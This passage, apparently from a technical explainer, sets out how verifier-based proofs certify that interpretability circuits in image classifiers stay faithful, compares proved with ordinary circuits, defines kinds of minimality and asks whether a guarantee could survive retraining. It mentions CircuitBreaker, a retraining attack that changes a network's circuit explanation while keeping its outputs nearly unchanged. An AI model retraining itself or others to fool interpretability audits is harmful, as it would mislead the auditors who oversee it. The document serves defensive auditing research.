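The second, patching robustness, keeps the reference image fixed and varies the values of the removed parts. Setting these values to zero is arbitrary, since a channel might never be zero when the network runs normally. Hadad and colleagues instead allow any combination of values that the removed parts take when the full network processes an image near the reference. The circuit's score must stay within δ of the network's for every such combination.

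To prove either guarantee, the researchers use a neural network verifier, a program that calculates limits on what a network can output for a range of inputs. When the limits are too loose to show whether the guarantee holds, the verifier divides the range into smaller cases and recalculates. Verifiers normally examine one network, so the researchers combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network.

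For input robustness, the joined network feeds the same image x to both halves. In the example above, the network's output lies between 0.85 and 1.10 and the circuit's between 0.85 and 1.05. Taken separately, these ranges guarantee only that the outputs differ by at most 0.25. Because both halves share x, the first term cancels and the limit drops to 0.05.

For patching robustness, the circuit receives the reference image and the full network receives a nearby one. Extra connections copy the values of the removed parts from the full network into the circuit.

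The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time. A component goes only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still meets the guarantee without it. The group compared this with an ordinary search that checks only the reference images:

| Network | Average circuit size, ordinary | Average circuit size, proved | Ordinary circuits with input robustness | Average time for a proved circuit |
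|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Every proved circuit has the guarantee because the search rejects any circuit without it, so the failures of the ordinary circuits are more informative. These circuits often failed under tiny changes to the images. On CIFAR-10, more than half no longer matched the network closely enough, even though no pixel value changed by more than 0.015. The proved circuits needed only one to three more components on average than the ordinary ones.

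What counts as "too far" depends on δ, and the correct category's score can change without changing the label. On MNIST, the group also tried a criterion that required the correct category to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under this criterion, 73% of the ordinary circuits passed, compared with 19.2% under the earlier one.

Patching results were similar. Of the circuits found by setting removed parts to zero, between 38% and 58% were robust to patching, depending on the network. The proved circuits for MNIST were smaller than the ordinary ones, with 17 neurons instead of 20. For CIFAR-10, however, all the methods kept about 65 of the network's 72 filters, or 90%, so the circuits explain very little.

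When the group let each MNIST pixel vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the ordinary circuits had input robustness, and the circuits with a proof grew to almost 29 neurons, most of that network.

These networks are far smaller than the classifiers in the retraining experiments. The smallest has eight filters, and each circuit covers only three reference images. The three images come from a single category, except for TaxiNet, which predicts a number instead of a category. Testing the about 185,000 kernels behind a conv5 head in AlexNet one at a time would take about 96 days if each query used the group's limit of 45 seconds. Many queries would probably run out of time, because verification gets harder as networks grow.

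### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues also ask whether a circuit contains anything unnecessary. Their example has two inputs, p and q, each either 0 or 1, and six components. Component 1 copies q, and components 2 and 3 copy p. Components 4 and 5 give 1 when p and q differ, and component 6 always gives 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components give 1, so its output always equals q.

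| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | 1 |

The locally minimal circuit contains two copies of p that cancel each other. Removing only one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both does not, so a search that tests one removal at a time keeps both. The same could happen in an image classifier with kernels that cancel each other.

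Removing components one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when a circuit has to meet both guarantees at once, under two conditions. First, the range of images that supplies values for the removed components must include the range of test images. Second, if one component takes some value on one image and another component takes some value on a second image, some image in the range must produce both values. Real networks probably rarely meet the second condition exactly.

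Accuracy lacks this property in ResNet-101. In Anani and colleagues' tests, it rose to a peak as the circuit grew, then fell as more channels were added back.

Finding the smallest possible circuit is harder. The group looks for blocking sets, which are collections of components whose removal breaks the full network. A working circuit has to contain at least one component from every blocking set, so the size of the smallest collection that does this is a lower limit on the circuit's size. In tests on MNIST, some circuits reached that limit, which proves that no smaller circuit would work.

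Even so, a model can have more than one minimal circuit. In the example, components 2 and 4 form a subset-minimal circuit, and so do 3 and 5. Component 1 does the same job alone. So a proof of minimality wouldn't establish whether the old or the new diagram of a retrained AlexNet shows the only mechanism.

### What each proof leaves out

| Proof | What may vary | What stays true | What has to stay fixed |
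|---|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | Up to r images in the concept dataset | Each included channel keeps its majority, and no excluded channel gains one | The weights, the search and its settings |
| Hadad and colleagues, input robustness | Every pixel of the reference images, by up to ε | The circuit's score stays within δ of the network's | The weights, the circuit and the values of the removed parts |
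| Hadad and colleagues, patching robustness | The values of the removed parts, within the range that nearby images produce | The circuit's score stays within δ of the network's | The weights, the circuit and the reference images |

Changing a search setting such as the cut-off can give a different circuit from the same data. *CIRCUS*, a 2026 paper on language models, runs the selection with several cut-offs and keeps only the connections that appear in every result. The resulting circuit was 28 times smaller than all the selections combined and retained 86% of the full graph's causal influence.

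None of these proofs covers a change to the network's weights. A researcher can rerun Anani and colleagues' procedure after retraining, but the new certificate will apply only to the new network. If retraining changed which channels score highest, the two certificates can cover different channels and both be valid.

### What a guarantee against retraining would need

Such a guarantee would have to limit which retrained networks it covers. Requiring nearly the same outputs isn't enough to ensure stable kernel rankings, because CircuitBreaker changed the rankings while AlexNet's outputs barely changed.

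Fixing the activations of every channel would be much stricter, but it still wouldn't determine the kernels. Suppose two channels always have the same activation and feed a third. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all give the third channel the same input, so the ranking of the two kernels can reverse without changing any activation.

Limiting how far the weights move is an awkward alternative, because a large move can be harmless. If someone doubles a channel's bias and all the weights leading into it, and halves all the weights leading out, the network still computes the same thing. Hamblin and colleagues' attribution scores don't change either, because each weight's gradient shrinks or grows to compensate. A limit on distance would exclude this change but might allow a much smaller one that alters the circuit.

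Earlier work calculated similar limits for other kinds of explanation. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much a gradient-based explanation can change when an adversary alters the input or the model's parameters by a bounded amount. The method replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges forwards through the network to the output, then backwards through the gradients.

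Hamblin's scores are also built from gradients, so the same approach could in principle give a range for each kernel. Suppose three kernels have scores of 0.20, 0.09 and 0.03, and the permitted weight changes could move them anywhere within 0.17–0.23, 0.05–0.14 and 0.00–0.07, respectively. In a circuit with room for two kernels, the first is certain to be included. The ranges of the other two overlap, so a valid certificate would have to leave both undecided. Such ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and in a network as deep as AlexNet they might overlap for nearly every kernel.

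One could also adapt the voting method by adding random noise to the weights, searching for the circuit, and repeating this many times. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If a channel gets more than 95% of the votes, a standard result implies that it keeps its majority under any change to the weights of length less than about 1.64σ, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

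That is a small distance in a large network. A conv5 head in AlexNet depends on about 1.9 million weights. With σ = 0.001, the guarantee would cover weight changes with a total length of up to 0.0016. Moving every weight by 0.0001, a tenth of the typical noise, would produce a change of length 0.14, more than 80 times the limit. Retraining can easily adjust millions of weights at once, so a certificate of this kind would probably not cover the attacks it was meant for.

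Proving that the old circuit still works might be more realistic than proving that a search would find it again. Hadad and colleagues' joined network could be adapted for this by fixing the images and letting the weights vary within a range, with the same changes in both halves. A successful proof would show that the same kernels still reproduce the head in every network within the range. A search could still rank other kernels higher, but an auditor would know that the original explanation remained sufficient.

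For ordinary retraining, a statistical guarantee may be enough. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) calculates confidence intervals for claims about circuits from a sample of interventions. The intervals remain valid even if the researcher checks the results along the way or chooses later interventions based on earlier ones. One could similarly retrain AlexNet many times with harmless objectives and estimate how often a circuit survives, which would also provide the missing baseline for CircuitBreaker. But the estimate would apply only to the kinds of retraining in the sample, and an attacker can choose another kind.
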